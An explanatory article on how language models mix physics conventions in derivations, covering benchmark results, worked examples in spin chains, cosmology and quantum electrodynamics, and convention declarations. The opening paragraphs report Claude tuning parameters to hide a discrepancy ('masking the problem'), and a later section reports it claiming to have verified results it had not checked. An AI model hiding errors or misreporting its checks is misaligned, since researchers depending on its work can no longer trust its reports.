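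Claude also hid discrepancies. It adjusted parameters to make plots agree, and when Schwartz questioned a suspicious ln 3, it replied that it had been "masking the problem". Mixed conventions often produce an unexplained constant like this, so a model that adjusts its result to remove the constant also removes evidence of the mixing. Schwartz eventually told Claude never to skip steps with phrases such as "this becomes" or "for consistency".

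Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in the central-charge problem from Liu and colleagues, where it cited references instead of correcting its calculation. A model that has learned the standard answer can restore a lost sign this way without locating the error.

### Mistakes in the Bethe ansatz

*Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model* gives more specific examples. Two physicists asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to solve three spin chains that had no published solutions. A spin chain is a row of atoms whose spins can point up or down. The Bethe ansatz, which Hans Bethe introduced in 1931, treats each flipped spin as a particle and produces equations for the particles' momenta, which determine the energy levels.

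ChatGPT solved all three models, with mistakes that it corrected after the physicists pointed them out. Three of the typical ones involved conventions or signs:

- The scattering factor S(p₁, p₂) had its two momenta in the wrong order.
- ChatGPT used the "checked" R-matrix instead of the standard one. An R-matrix describes what happens to the internal states of two particles when they meet, and the checked version, written with a small v-shaped mark over the R, also swaps the particles.
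- The equations contained an extra minus sign.

The physicists remark that a human researcher could easily make the same mistakes before settling all the conventions and running all the checks.

Bethe's original model, a ring of L atoms in which neighbouring spins interact, illustrates the effect of the first mistake. The factor S is the phase that two flipped spins pick up when they pass each other, and swapping their momenta inverts it. Authors can define S either way, as long as their equations for the momenta match that definition.

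For two flipped spins with momenta p and −p, the correct equation reduces to e^{ipL} = e^{ip}, so p is a multiple of 2π/(L − 1). With the momenta in the wrong order, it becomes e^{ipL} = e^{−ip}, and p is a multiple of 2π/(L + 1). In suitable units, each flipped spin has energy 2(1 − cos p). On a ring of four atoms, the correct equation gives p = 2π/3 and a total energy of 6. The wrong equation gives 2.76 or 7.24, but the ring's only energy levels are 0, 2, 4 and 6.

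An extra minus sign is harder to detect on such a small ring. The equation e^{ipL} = −e^{ip} allows p = π/3, which gives an energy of 2. That is a real level, so comparing it with the list of levels wouldn't reveal the mistake. On a ring of five atoms, the same equation gives energies of 1.17 and 6.83, neither of which is a level.

A computer can find the exact energy levels of a short chain directly from the chain's definition, without using the Bethe ansatz. The physicists checked ChatGPT's equations by comparing the energies those equations give with the exact levels. They report that wrong equations almost always give wrong energies, so testing a few randomly chosen solutions is usually enough.

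The physicists at first let ChatGPT make the comparison by writing and running Python scripts. It sometimes reported energies that weren't among the chain's levels, but only when the derivation contained a mistake that correct numbers would have exposed. They then switched to calculating the exact levels with a separate program.

### Several likely continuations

Menzo and colleagues propose that language models mix conventions because their training text contains incompatible ones. At most points in a derivation, the syntax and the preceding text largely determine what comes next, but several continuations can be likely at a sign or factor that depends on a convention.

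Their example is a program that calculates how fast a spinless particle decays into a fermion and its antiparticle. Once the model has written the amplitude, the remaining steps are mechanical, but the program still contains about 15 critical choices. One is the sign of the mass term in the spin sum, which is γ^μp_μ + m for the particle and γ^μp_μ − m for the antiparticle. Others include the sign of γ5 in the conjugate of the interaction and the power of the decaying particle's mass in the rate formula. Some of these choices depend on conventions, while others are just places where the model could make an ordinary mistake.

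If each choice has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 15 are right is

0.95¹⁵ = 0.46.

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance of getting all 15 choices right is 74 per cent. Menzo and colleagues assume both error rates, so neither 46 nor 74 per cent is a measured success rate. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting all 15 right, a model could get only about one choice in 1,500 wrong.

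They also estimate the total uncertainty of the choices using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different options. They suppose that 10 to 30 tokens are plausible at each choice, which gives an upper bound of 45 to 75 bits for all 15 choices. A model would reach this bound only if the plausible tokens were about equally likely, but it would then usually choose a wrong one, which does not fit the 5 per cent error rate. If the right token has a probability of 95 per cent and 29 others share the rest, the entropy is about half a bit per choice, or 8 bits in all.

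The assumption of independence is also doubtful for conventions. A metric signature is right if it agrees with the rest of the derivation, whereas a choice in an ordinary calculation is right or wrong by itself. Suppose a derivation depends on the signature in four places, and a model chooses the mostly-minus signature with a probability of 90 per cent each time, regardless of what it has already written. The chance that all four choices agree is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 66 per cent. If the two signatures are equally likely, it falls to 12.5 per cent.

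A real model takes account of what it has already written, so it should do better than this. An early line that uses mostly plus makes mostly plus more likely later. Mixing happens when that influence is too weak, for example because the line is far back in a long document or because a formula almost always appears in the other signature. This could explain why Schwartz saw the problem with non-standard conventions, where the usual formulas conflict with the chosen convention.

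Menzo and colleagues also argue that adding more reference material to the prompt clarifies the task, but the model still has to find the right convention when it needs it. They expect this to become less reliable as the text gets longer. The curve they use to illustrate this is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. They use the argument to support software that fixes the conventions itself.

None of the studies described here has confirmed this explanation by examining the probabilities a model assigns at convention-dependent tokens in a long derivation. It does fit the observed errors, which tend to be familiar formulas used in the wrong place.

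### Slipping back to standard physics

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether models keep to unfamiliar rules by giving them descriptions of imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. A model that falls back on a memorized textbook formula therefore gets a recognizably wrong answer.

In the first of the three worlds, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The second follows Aristotle's mechanics. The third, called Decay World, has unfamiliar laws in four areas of physics.

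Each test had four stages:

1. The model read 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and inferred rules from them.
2. It rewrote the rules in a form that someone else could apply.
3. It used them to make quantitative predictions about new situations.
4. It reviewed its own work for errors.

Each stage ran in a new session, so the model saw only the text it had produced earlier. Two language models judged the results, and a person reviewed cases where the two disagreed by more than 25 per cent. A run passed only if it met every required criterion in the first three stages.

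Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's and none of 15 in Decay World. In Decay World, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they reverted to relations from standard physics.

The F = mv world is a simple example of how this can happen. A constant force there produces a constant speed, so pushing an object for twice as long moves it twice as far. Under the real law, an object that starts at rest goes four times as far. Someone who used the wrong law would correctly predict that the distance increases but get the ratio wrong by a factor of 2.

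The fourth stage, the model's review, usually missed such errors. In each world, when an earlier stage contained an error, the review reported none at least two-thirds of the time. Schwartz had a similar problem with Claude, which reported verifying results it hadn't checked.

Changing a law of physics from F = ma to F = mv changes the predictions, whereas changing the metric signature does not. The models also had to infer the laws from observations, which is harder than following a stated convention. The low pass rates therefore don't indicate how often a model would abandon a metric signature. The failures do show the same type of error as mixed conventions, in which a model replaces a relation it had adopted for the task with a familiar one.

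Liu and colleagues saw the same type of error with ordinary physics. In one problem, the definitions fixed the normalization of a conserved charge. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, derived the correct expression, Q/e + θeg/(8π²). Here e is the coupling, θ is a parameter of the theory, and Q and g are electric and magnetic quantities defined in the problem. The model then multiplied this by e so that the first term became the electric charge in its usual normalization.

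Both expressions describe the same physics, but only the first answers the question. If a longer derivation had used the second expression with the problem's definitions, the result would have been wrong by a factor of e. Other models reversed the sign of a quantity they had derived correctly in the specified convention, or used a well-known normalization instead of the one in the problem.

### What the error counts include

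Liu and colleagues call these "strong-prior errors" because the model's prior expectations override the problem or the model's own derivation. They used Claude Opus 5 to assign each wrong answer to one of four categories.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Higher-scoring half of the models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation error | 21.6% | 18.6% |
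| Strong-prior error | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 31.5% | 20.8% |

The better models make fewer strong-prior errors, but those errors are a larger share of their mistakes. The higher-scoring half got about 5 per cent of the problems wrong, and the others about a third. Strong-prior errors therefore account for roughly 1 per cent of all answers from the better models and 4 per cent from the rest. Other errors, particularly mistakes in the physics, have fallen faster as models have improved.

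These percentages don't measure how often models mix conventions. The category also includes recalled formulas that have nothing to do with conventions, and answers that use the wrong convention throughout. It leaves out some mixing, because when a model combines two conventions by oversight, the error can fall under another category.

In one answer, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, mixed two normalizations when calculating a Higgs mass. The problem gave the Higgs field as v + h, where v is constant and h varies. The kinetic term for h was (∂h)², twice the standard size, and the potential contained 2λ²v²h², where λ is a coupling. In the standard normalization, the kinetic term is ½(∂h)² and the potential contains ½m²h², so the mass can be read from the coefficient of h². Terra applied this rule even though the kinetic term was not in standard form, and got m² = 4λ²v².

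The kinetic term was twice the standard size, so the correct value is half as large, m² = 2λ²v². Terra had applied a formula for one field normalization to a field with another, and the coupling it then calculated was too large by a factor of √2. Liu and colleagues use this as their example of a calculation error.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined longer derivations. Its benchmark includes 63 problems based on published results, most with four or five parts. Five models working without tools each answered, on average, 80 to 88 per cent of a problem's parts correctly, but got every part right in only 49 to 68 per cent of the problems. Of the 133 responses with at least one mistake, 78 had exactly one incorrect part.

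These results also allow a rough check of the assumption that errors are independent. The models got 211 of 1,395 parts wrong, or 15 per cent. If those errors had been independent, about 49 per cent of the responses would have been entirely correct. In fact 58 per cent were, because the errors clustered in certain responses. If convention errors cluster too, multiplying the chances of success, as Menzo and colleagues do, underestimates the chance of a clean derivation.

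Zhang and colleagues put the 211 errors into four categories: 70 conceptual errors, 84 calculation errors, 10 gaps in a derivation, and 47 incomplete or unsupported answers. None of the categories is for conventions, and two of their examples show that similar mistakes can fall into different categories.

In the first, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to work out a relation between three rotations from definitions in the problem. The definitions give M₁₃, but the model got −M₁₃. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the convention throughout the calculation could have reversed the sign. They classify the wrong sign as a calculation error because the response kept the problem's definitions.

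In the other example, Qwen3.7-Max correctly found the frequencies at which a string oscillates, then used them directly as the string's energies. But the frequencies and the energy referred to different time variables, and the model left out the factor relating them, which the problem had specified. This omission resembles the missing 2π in the photon's energy. Zhang and colleagues classify the string error as conceptual.

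Conceptual and calculation errors together make up 154 of the 211 wrong parts, or 11 per cent of all the parts the models attempted. Mixed conventions could have caused anywhere from a few of these errors to most of them.

Giving models a computer algebra system and other tools doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of answers, with and without tools, on a second set of problems, each made by changing a condition in a published paper. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The models could also compute more in one setting than in the other, so the tools may not explain the whole drop. Software can prevent a lost sign in the algebra, but it will accurately manipulate a formula even if the formula comes from the wrong convention.

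The error categories in *PRL-BENCH* and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* also combine mixed conventions with other errors, so none of these studies gives a rate for mixed conventions alone.

### Near-perfect scores on short problems

Recent models do very well on problems that state their conventions. GPT-6.1 Sol, from OpenAI, answered all 75 of Liu and colleagues' problems correctly, and five other models missed one each. Scores this high would be unlikely if models often lost track of the metric signature within a single graduate-level problem.

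The problems do make it easier to stay consistent, though. One asks for the propagator of a massive particle with spin 1, such as the Z boson. It specifies a mostly plus metric, the sign and the 2π of the Fourier transform, and the meaning of p·x, and tells the model to set ε to zero. The reference answer is

−i(η^νρ + p^νp^ρ/m²)/(p² + m²).

In the mostly minus signature, both plus signs become minus signs. A model that defaulted to this convention, which is more common in particle physics, would therefore get the answer wrong. The metric is stated only a few lines before the step that depends on it.

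Liu and colleagues wrote the problems this way deliberately. They tried an early version on Claude Sonnet 5, looked for missing assumptions and unspecified conventions, and rewrote the problems to include them. This makes the grading fairer, but it also removes the task of working out the conventions of several papers and translating between them, which researchers can't avoid.

A research project also has many more chances for error than a single problem. A perfect score on 75 problems is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent on similar ones. If a project had 102 steps, as Schwartz's plan did, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of completing them all without error would be 36 per cent. At 4 per cent per step, it would be less than 2 per cent. The odds would be better if errors clustered, but could be worse because conventions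 must be carried from one step to the next.

Schwartz's experience may also be out of date. Liu and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5, the model he used, but its successor, Opus 4.6, got 85.3 per cent of their problems right, and Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, got 98.7 per cent. A newer model might keep to non-standard conventions better over a project as long as his, but we can't tell from scores on short problems with stated conventions.

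## Combining formulas from sources with different conventions

A research derivation takes formulas from several sources, and each formula depends on definitions that may appear many pages away from it in its source. A benchmark problem that states its conventions has a single set of definitions.

### Where a model gets its formulas

A language model can recall a formula from its training, read it in a paper, take it from a tool's output or find it in notes from an earlier session.

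When a model recalls a formula, it can't look up what the symbols meant in the original source. Even the source might not help, because Menzo and colleagues point out that texts in the training data often use a convention without declaring it. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, warn that models may fall back on memorized solutions when a familiar problem changes, and say that models mix SI and natural units. Their position paper doesn't measure how often either happens.

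A model can miss a formula's conventions even when it reads the formula in a paper, because search tools often return short passages instead of whole papers, and the passage with the formula may not include the definitions. Cosmologists, for example, use a power spectrum P(k) to describe how strongly a field varies at each wavenumber k. *Large-Scale Structure of the Universe and Cosmological Perturbation Theory*, a 2002 review by Bernardeau and colleagues, gives its definition of the Fourier transform in chapter 2, among the equations for the flow of matter, but discusses the power spectrum in chapter 3. *Measuring the galaxy power spectrum with future redshift surveys* defines P(k) in Appendix D and warns there that definitions in the literature differ by factors such as (2π)³.

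A tool's output may be only a column of numbers, with no indication of the convention used. *The cosmic variance of Omega* (2008) notes that the power spectrum P(k) depends on how an author normalizes the Fourier transform, and uses the same normalization as CAMB, a program that computes such spectra. A derivation that includes CAMB's output must also use that normalization or convert the numbers.

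Numerical Fourier transforms add another choice, because a computer replaces the integral with a sum over grid cells. *Connecting CO Intensity Mapping to Molecular Gas and Star Formation* (2015) multiplies this sum by the volume of a cell. If each cell is 2 units wide, that volume is 8, and leaving it out makes the power spectrum 64 times too small.

Notes from an earlier session can also omit definitions. Lu and colleagues describe a research note that uses H for the energy of a set of spins and then for the same energy rewritten in terms of particles called fermions. They report that models often confuse the properties of the two versions. If a session's summary keeps H but omits the change of variables, the model in the next session cannot determine which version H refers to.

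### A spectrum 248 times too large

Quantum fluctuations during inflation give a massless field φ a power spectrum that is easy to calculate. The wave equation for χ = aφ in de Sitter space, with M = 0, is χ″ + (k² − 2H²a²)χ = 0. The scale factor is a = −1/(Hη), where the time η runs from minus infinity to zero, so the last term is 2/η². The solution that starts out as an ordinary vacuum wave is

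χ = (1 − i/(kη)) e^{−ikη}/√(2k).

Dividing by a and taking the squared magnitude gives (H²/2k³)(1 + k²η²). As η approaches zero, this becomes P(k) = H²/(2k³).

That value holds for a forward Fourier transform with no prefactor and a spectrum defined by ⟨φ_**k**φ_**k′**⟩ = (2π)³δ³(**k** + **k′**)P(k), where angle brackets denote an average. The field's variance at a point is then the integral of P over d³k/(2π)³. Integrating over angles turns d³k into 4πk²dk, so each unit of ln k adds 4πk³P/(2π)³, or k³P/(2π²), to the variance. Elliston (2013), in *Observable predictions of generalised inflationary scenarios*, calls this quantity the dimensionless power spectrum. For the massless field it equals (H/2π)².

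The review by Bernardeau and colleagues puts (2π)⁻³ in the forward transform and no factor in front of the delta function. The first change divides the average by (2π)⁶ and the second multiplies P by (2π)³, so the review's P is smaller by a factor of (2π)³. *Cosmic Structure Formation in the Non-linear Regime* (2024) compares its conventions with the review's and gives the variance in the review's conventions as the integral of 4πk²P over k, so the same dimensionless spectrum is 4πk³P.

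Suppose a writer derives P = H²/(2k³) with the first set of definitions, then takes 4πk³P from a text that follows the review. The result is

4πk³ × H²/(2k³) = 2πH²,

which is too large by a factor of (2π)³, or about 248.

The wrong result has the right units and doesn't depend on k, so it is scale-invariant, as it should be for a massless field in de Sitter space. Cosmologists test models of inflation partly through the spectrum's tilt (how it changes with k) and the ratio of the gravitational-wave spectrum to the spectrum of density variations. A constant factor doesn't affect the tilt, and it cancels from the ratio if the writer uses the same formula for both spectra.

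Comparing a prediction with the measured size of the density variations may not reveal the error, because many models have a free parameter that physicists choose to match the measurement. Elliston quotes a dimensionless spectrum of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. One such model, which *TASI Lectures on Inflation* (2009) uses as a worked example, has the potential ½m²φ². The predicted spectrum is proportional to m², and matching the measurement requires m to be about 1.5 × 10¹³ GeV if the variations formed when the universe still had a factor of e⁶⁰ to expand. The mixed derivation matches the measurement equally well, but with the wrong particle mass, about 10¹² GeV.

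Knowing the prefactor of the forward transform isn't enough to choose the right formula for the dimensionless spectrum. *Measuring the galaxy power spectrum with future redshift surveys* uses no prefactor and puts (2π)³ in front of the delta function, but it mentions an earlier paper that has (2π)⁶ there. With the same transform, the dimensionless spectrum in terms of that paper's P is 4πk³P. According to *Thermal SZ fluctuations in the ICM* (2016), X-ray astronomers typically move the 2π into the exponent and use q = k/(2π) as the wavenumber. Their dimensionless spectrum is 4πq³P. If an author writes k for q, a reader could easily mistake this for the review's formula.

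*Cosmic Structure Formation in the Non-linear Regime* also shows the effect of leaving the 2π factors out of both the forward transform and the delta function's coefficient. The correlation function, which compares the field's values at two points, is then no longer simply the inverse transform of P.

| Definitions | Forward transform | Factor before the delta function | P for the massless field | Dimensionless spectrum |
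|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the galaxy power spectrum with future redshift surveys* | no prefactor | (2π)³ | H²/(2k³) | k³P/(2π²) |
| Earlier paper it mentions | no prefactor | (2π)⁶ | H²/(16π³k³) | 4πk³P |
| *Large-Scale Structure of the Universe and Cosmological Perturbation Theory* | (2π)⁻³ | 1 | H²/(16π³k³) | 4πk³P |
| X-ray studies, from *Thermal SZ fluctuations in the ICM* | no prefactor, 2π in the exponent | 1 | H²/(16π³q³) | 4πq³P |
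| Unmatched case in *Cosmic Structure Formation in the Non-linear Regime* | no prefactor | 1 | 4π³H²/k³ | k³P/(16π⁵) |

Multiplying the last two columns gives (H/2π)² in every row. Multiplying entries from different rows can make the result too large or too small by a factor of 248, or by 248².

### Photon and Z exchange with one vertex reversed

An electron and a positron can annihilate into a muon and an antimuon through a photon or a Z boson. The amplitude is the sum of a photon term and a Z term. Each term contains one coupling for the vertex where the electron and positron meet and another for the vertex where the muons emerge.

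The overall sign of the Z couplings is a convention, because replacing the Z field with its negative changes nothing measurable. Reversing the sign of both Z vertices leaves their product unchanged. But if a writer takes the electron's vertex from one text and the muon's from another that uses the opposite sign convention, the whole Z term changes sign. Menzo and colleagues list a related choice, the sign of the covariant derivative (the expression that couples particles to force fields), among those that must be consistent throughout a calculation.

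The probability is proportional to

|A_γ + A_Z|² = |A_γ|² + |A_Z|² + 2 Re(A_γA_Z*),

where A_γ and A_Z are the photon and Z terms. The two squares are still right, but the last term, the interference, has the wrong sign.

At a collision energy of 35 GeV, well below the Z's mass of 91 GeV, this mistake changes the total rate by only about 0.1 per cent, because the interference nearly cancels when summed over all directions and spins. It has a much larger effect on the muons' directions. To leading order, the number of negative muons that continue into the electron's forward hemisphere, minus the number that go backwards, is −9 per cent of the total, but the mixed derivation gives +9 per cent. Experiments at the PETRA collider in Hamburg measured a negative value at similar energies in the 1980s.

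Other comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake. At much lower energies the Z term is negligible, and at a collision energy equal to the Z's mass the interference almost vanishes. Checking each vertex against a measured decay rate wouldn't help either, because the rate at which the Z decays into muons depends on the square of the coupling.

### How to import a formula

A writer can prevent these errors by treating each borrowed formula as something to convert and test:

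1. Find the definitions in the source that the formula came from.
2. Translate the formula into the conventions of the derivation.
3. Use the translated formula to reproduce a known result.
4. Record where the formula came from and what was changed.

For a power spectrum, the writer needs to know the source's forward transform, the factor in front of the delta function and the meaning of the wavenumber. If the source doesn't give these, the writer has to infer them from its other equations.

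A reliable way to convert between conventions is to equate their expressions for a quantity that must have the same value in both. *Thermal SZ fluctuations in the ICM* does this with the variance of the field in ordinary space and finds that 4πq³P in the X-ray convention corresponds to k³P/(2π²) in the paper's own convention.

*Large-scale bias in the Universe* prints some of its results for general conventions, which makes them easier to translate. It writes the prefactor of the forward transform as A and the factor before the delta function as D. P is then (2π)³A²/D times the Fourier integral of the correlation function. The review by Bernardeau and colleagues has A = (2π)⁻³ and D = 1, which makes P smaller by a factor of (2π)³, as found above.

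The known result in the third step can come from a constructed example instead of an experiment. Take a field whose correlation function is e^{−r²/(2L²)}, where r is the distance between two points and L is a fixed length. Its variance is 1 by construction, and with no prefactor on the forward Fourier transform, its spectrum is P = (2π)^{3/2}L³e^{−k²L²/2}. Integrating k³P/(2π²) over ln k gives the correct variance of 1, while integrating 4πk³P gives about 248.

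The test has to be one that the convention could affect, which rules out scale invariance here.

Testing is necessary even when a source states its definitions, because the source may contain a mix of its own. A problem in *TASI Lectures on Inflation* uses a mostly minus metric and prints the scalar curvature of an expanding universe as

R = 6[ä/a + (ȧ/a)² + k/a²],

where k now describes the curvature of space. Contracting the Ricci tensor printed on the same line with that metric gives −6 instead of 6. This is the same sign conflict as in the earlier three-line derivation about de Sitter space. A reader who works through the problem, which asks for a derivation of the equation for the expansion rate, will find the wrong sign. A model that copies only the formula for R won't.

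The record should include the source's version and equation number, the original formula, the translation and the test. It should also make clear whether the formula is already in the new convention, because a later session might otherwise translate it again. Menzo and colleagues argue that reference material works best when a model receives it while making the relevant decision, which is a reason to keep the record next to the formula. They expect this timing to make errors less likely, but not to rule them out.

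### Automating a repository of dark matter limits

*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) tests systems that do this kind of importing on a large scale. Experiments that search for light dark matter particles publish their limits as curves, which show how strongly a particle of each mass could interact without having been detected. The public repository AxionLimits tracks more than 600 of these limits, and one volunteer does most of the maintenance.

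Papers plot the same limit in many ways, for instance as a coupling g, its square, a decay rate or a lifetime. Often the conversion is only in the repository's plotting code. A model that extracts the curve correctly can therefore still plot it many orders of magnitude from its correct position.

Yuan and Ramanathan compared a fixed pipeline with an agent. In the pipeline, a language model reads the curve and names the plotted quantity, and ordinary code converts it using a registry of reviewed conversions. The agent chooses how to read the paper, writes its own code and does the conversion itself, without the registry. Its prompt defines the standard variable for each type of coupling and includes an instruction to report the paper's own variable if the agent can't convert it to the standard one, because "a truthful native declaration is far better than a guessed conversion".

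Some entries in the registry are simple, such as taking a square root when a paper plots the square of a coupling. Others involve factors that are easy to miss. One common coupling between neutrons and axions, a dark matter candidate, has to be multiplied by twice the neutron's mass. The values in a data file from the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory have to be multiplied by just the mass, so applying the usual rule would double the limit.

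Yuan and Ramanathan derived the conversion factors with an AI physics assistant, then checked them against the repository's code and the original literature. For one conversion, which also depends on the particle's mass and the density of dark matter, they compared papers that publish curves in both variables. The results agreed to within factors of about 1.3 to 1.8. This comparison would expose a large error but couldn't by itself rule out a missing √2.

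#### Converting twice and overriding labels

An early version of the pipeline left some conversion to the model. One paper had plotted the square of an electron coupling, and sometimes both the model and the registry took the square root, or neither did, so correct readings ended up off by a factor of about 10⁸. Yuan and Ramanathan then told the model to return the plotted values unchanged and did all conversion in the registry. After that, the same curve came within about 10 per cent of the reference.

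The model could still convert the values and label them as unconverted, so each converter checks whether the numbers have a plausible size for the declared quantity. These couplings are far smaller than 1, so their squares are much smaller still. If a model labels a curve as squared but the values are in the usual range for an unsquared coupling, the pipeline overrides the label and skips the square root. In one case this prevented a millionfold error.

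The scorer, which also uses the registry, overrode labels in this way for 7 of the 261 comparisons with the best pipeline and for none of the agents' comparisons. Yuan and Ramanathan describe the method as a heuristic that doesn't independently verify the convention. It works only when two conventions give values of very different sizes. It couldn't detect a missing factor of 2 in twice the neutron's mass, because both values would look plausible.

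#### Scores and what they can detect

The benchmark contains 329 papers with measured limits, and the scorer compares each extracted curve with the one in AxionLimits. An extraction succeeds if each curve covers more than 90 per cent of the other's mass range and at least 90 per cent of the compared points agree within a factor of two. All three models are from Anthropic.

| Model | Agent: agreement at 90% of points | Agent: success | Pipeline: agreement at 90% of points | Pipeline: success |
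|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.6% | 45.4% | 38.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 8.6% | 13.1% | 3.4% |

The percentages leave out papers for which the scorer couldn't make a comparison. With Fable 5, the pipeline's convention remained unresolved in nine of these papers, while the agent had no such cases.

Some of the agent's advantage came from handling conventions better. In a search for decaying dark matter, the agent used the paper's equation to convert the plotted decay rate into a coupling, whereas the pipeline quoted the equation but did not convert the values. The agent also traced some curves more accurately, so the scores don't show how much of the difference is due to conventions. They also don't show that a registry is a bad idea, since the two systems differed in many other ways.

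Some convention errors fall within the tolerance. An otherwise correct curve would pass if it were missing a factor of √2, but not if it were off by a factor of (2π)³.

The benchmark can miss an error in the registry, however large, because the scorer converts both curves to the same variable and then takes the difference of their logarithms. Suppose the paper and the repository both give the axion–neutron coupling in its unconverted form, and the registry multiplies by the neutron's mass instead of twice the mass. Both curves would be too low by a factor of two, but their difference would still be zero, as it would be with a factor of 248.

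If only one of the curves needs converting, the wrong factor does affect the score. A correct extraction can then look wrong, for example when the agent has converted its curve properly but the scorer converts the reference with the faulty registry. Yuan and Ramanathan therefore call for testing the conversion factors separately, in code and against the literature.

They also require a human expert to approve every change, and none of the pipeline's proposals has entered the main repository. Tracking each curve's source has already proved useful. In July 2026, a preprint was withdrawn two days after the system extracted a limit from it. The system's weekly check found the withdrawal and proposed removing the curve.

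## Requiring a written declaration of conventions

A writer who imports a formula has to translate it into the derivation's conventions, which is hard if nobody has written them down. A declaration is a list of these conventions, made before the derivation starts.

### What to put in a declaration

Some physics software comes with a declaration of its conventions. Matchete, a program for calculations in quantum field theory, has a page that lists its metric signature, the sign of its covariant derivative, the trace of its generators and a few other choices. The page attributes these conventions to the textbook by Michael Peskin and Daniel Schroeder, but it sets ε⁰¹²³ = +1, while the textbook sets ε⁰¹²³ = −1. The symbol ε^μνρσ, which equals +1, −1 or 0 depending on its indices, appears in terms that distinguish left from right, so someone who relied only on the textbook's name could get the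 sign of those terms wrong. A declaration should therefore spell out each choice even if it also names a book.

The declaration should also separate the conventions a writer chooses from those that follow from these choices, and give a test equation for each. A test equation is a short equation that holds under only one of the options, such as p² = m² for the mostly minus signature. Test equations are clearer than labels such as (+,+,+), which mean different things to different authors, because anyone can compare an equation with a line of the derivation.

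The equation E² = |**p**|² + m² cannot serve as a test of the signature because it holds in both. The same is true of the usual photon propagator if the author omits iε. The equation (□ + m²)φ = 0 identifies the signature only if □ has its usual definition, which Jenkins reverses. A good test equation therefore contains only symbols already defined in the declaration.

Some entries also need to state where they apply, because a definition can change partway through a text. Bai and Huang first define t as (p₁ + p₃)², treating all particles as incoming. When they reverse p₃ to describe an outgoing particle, t becomes (p₁ − p₃)². Both definitions give t = −|**q**|² at low energy, where **q** is the transferred momentum, but a declaration with only one of them would be wrong for part of the paper.

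### A sample for quantum electrodynamics

Quantum electrodynamics is the theory of electrons and light. In the Dirac equation, the covariant derivative D_μ replaces the ordinary derivative ∂_μ and couples electrons to the electromagnetic potential A_μ. The sample below sets ħ and c to 1. It writes the electron's charge as −e, with e positive, and the ordinary electrostatic potential as A⁰.

| Entry | Declared choice | Free or fixed | Test equation |
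|---|---|---|---|
| Metric signature | mostly minus | free | p² = m² |
| Gamma matrices | γ^μγ^ν + γ^νγ^μ = 2η^μν | free | (γ⁰)² = 1 |
| Fourier prefactors | 1 forward, 1/(2π)⁴ inverse | free, if their product is 1/(2π)⁴ | δ⁴(x) transforms to 1 |
| Fourier signs | e^{+ip·x} forward, e^{−ip·x} inverse | fixed by the metric, if p is the physical momentum | i∂_μf transforms to p_μ times the transform of f |
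| One-particle states | overlap 2E(2π)³δ³(**p** − **q**) | free | summing over states uses d³p/((2π)³2E) |
| Spinors | ūu = 2m | fixed by the states, if each incoming electron contributes a factor u | u†u = 2E |
| Units of charge | Heaviside–Lorentz | free | e² = 4πα, so e = 0.303 |
| Covariant derivative of the electron field | D_μ = ∂_μ − ieA_μ | fixed by the metric and the meanings of e and A⁰ | an electron at rest where A⁰ = V has energy m − eV |

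Many calculations need more entries in the declaration. A photon propagator requires a choice of gauge, which selects one of the many potentials that describe the same fields, and a calculation with loops requires a renormalization scheme.

The declaration also determines formulas that a writer might otherwise copy from a book. With these conventions, the electron propagator is i(γ^μp_μ + m)/(p² − m² + iε), the factor for an electron interacting with a photon is +ieγ^μ, and the decay rate formula contains a factor of 1/(2E) for each particle. Deriving these formulas from the table is safer than adding them as separate choices.

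### How a declaration can contradict itself

A writer who fills in three signs separately can produce eight combinations of the metric signature, the exponent of an incoming particle's wave (e^{−ip·x} or e^{+ip·x}) and the covariant derivative (∂_μ + iqA_μ or ∂_μ − iqA_μ, where q is the particle's charge). But practically all physicists write a wave of energy E as e^{−iEt}, and a charge q in a potential V must have potential energy qV. To meet both requirements, the mostly minus signature needs e^{−ip·x} and ∂_μ + iqA_μ, and the mostly plus signature needs e^{+ip·x} and ∂_μ − iqA_μ. The other six combinations are inconsistent, although each sign choice in them is correct in some textbook.

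The meaning of e causes a similar problem. Peskin and Schroeder write D_μ = ∂_μ + ieA_μ for the electron, where e is the electron's negative charge. If a writer adds that formula to the sample declaration, where e is 0.303, the electron would have a positive charge. A proton would then repel it, so hydrogen atoms couldn't exist. A leading-order calculation of electrons scattering off a nucleus wouldn't expose the mistake, because attraction and repulsion give the same probability.

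Normalizations can also conflict. For example, a declaration is inconsistent if it lists ūu = 1 for the spinors and a factor of 1/(2E) for each electron in the decay rate.

Sometimes an author can put the same factor in either of two places. SPECTRAX-GK, a plasma simulation program, has one setting that includes a factor of 1/B² in the squared wavenumber, where B is the magnetic field strength, and another that scales by B at a later step. To match its reference program, a user has to turn the first on and leave the second at zero. The documentation gives both settings together, which makes it harder to accidentally apply the factor twice.

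SPECTRAX-GK also has automated tests for what its developers call its "normalization contract". These tests are designed to fail if a normalization changes, so running them serves the same purpose as checking test equations. A derivation in ordinary prose gets no such check unless its writer or a reviewer does it.

### What Get Physics Done stores and checks

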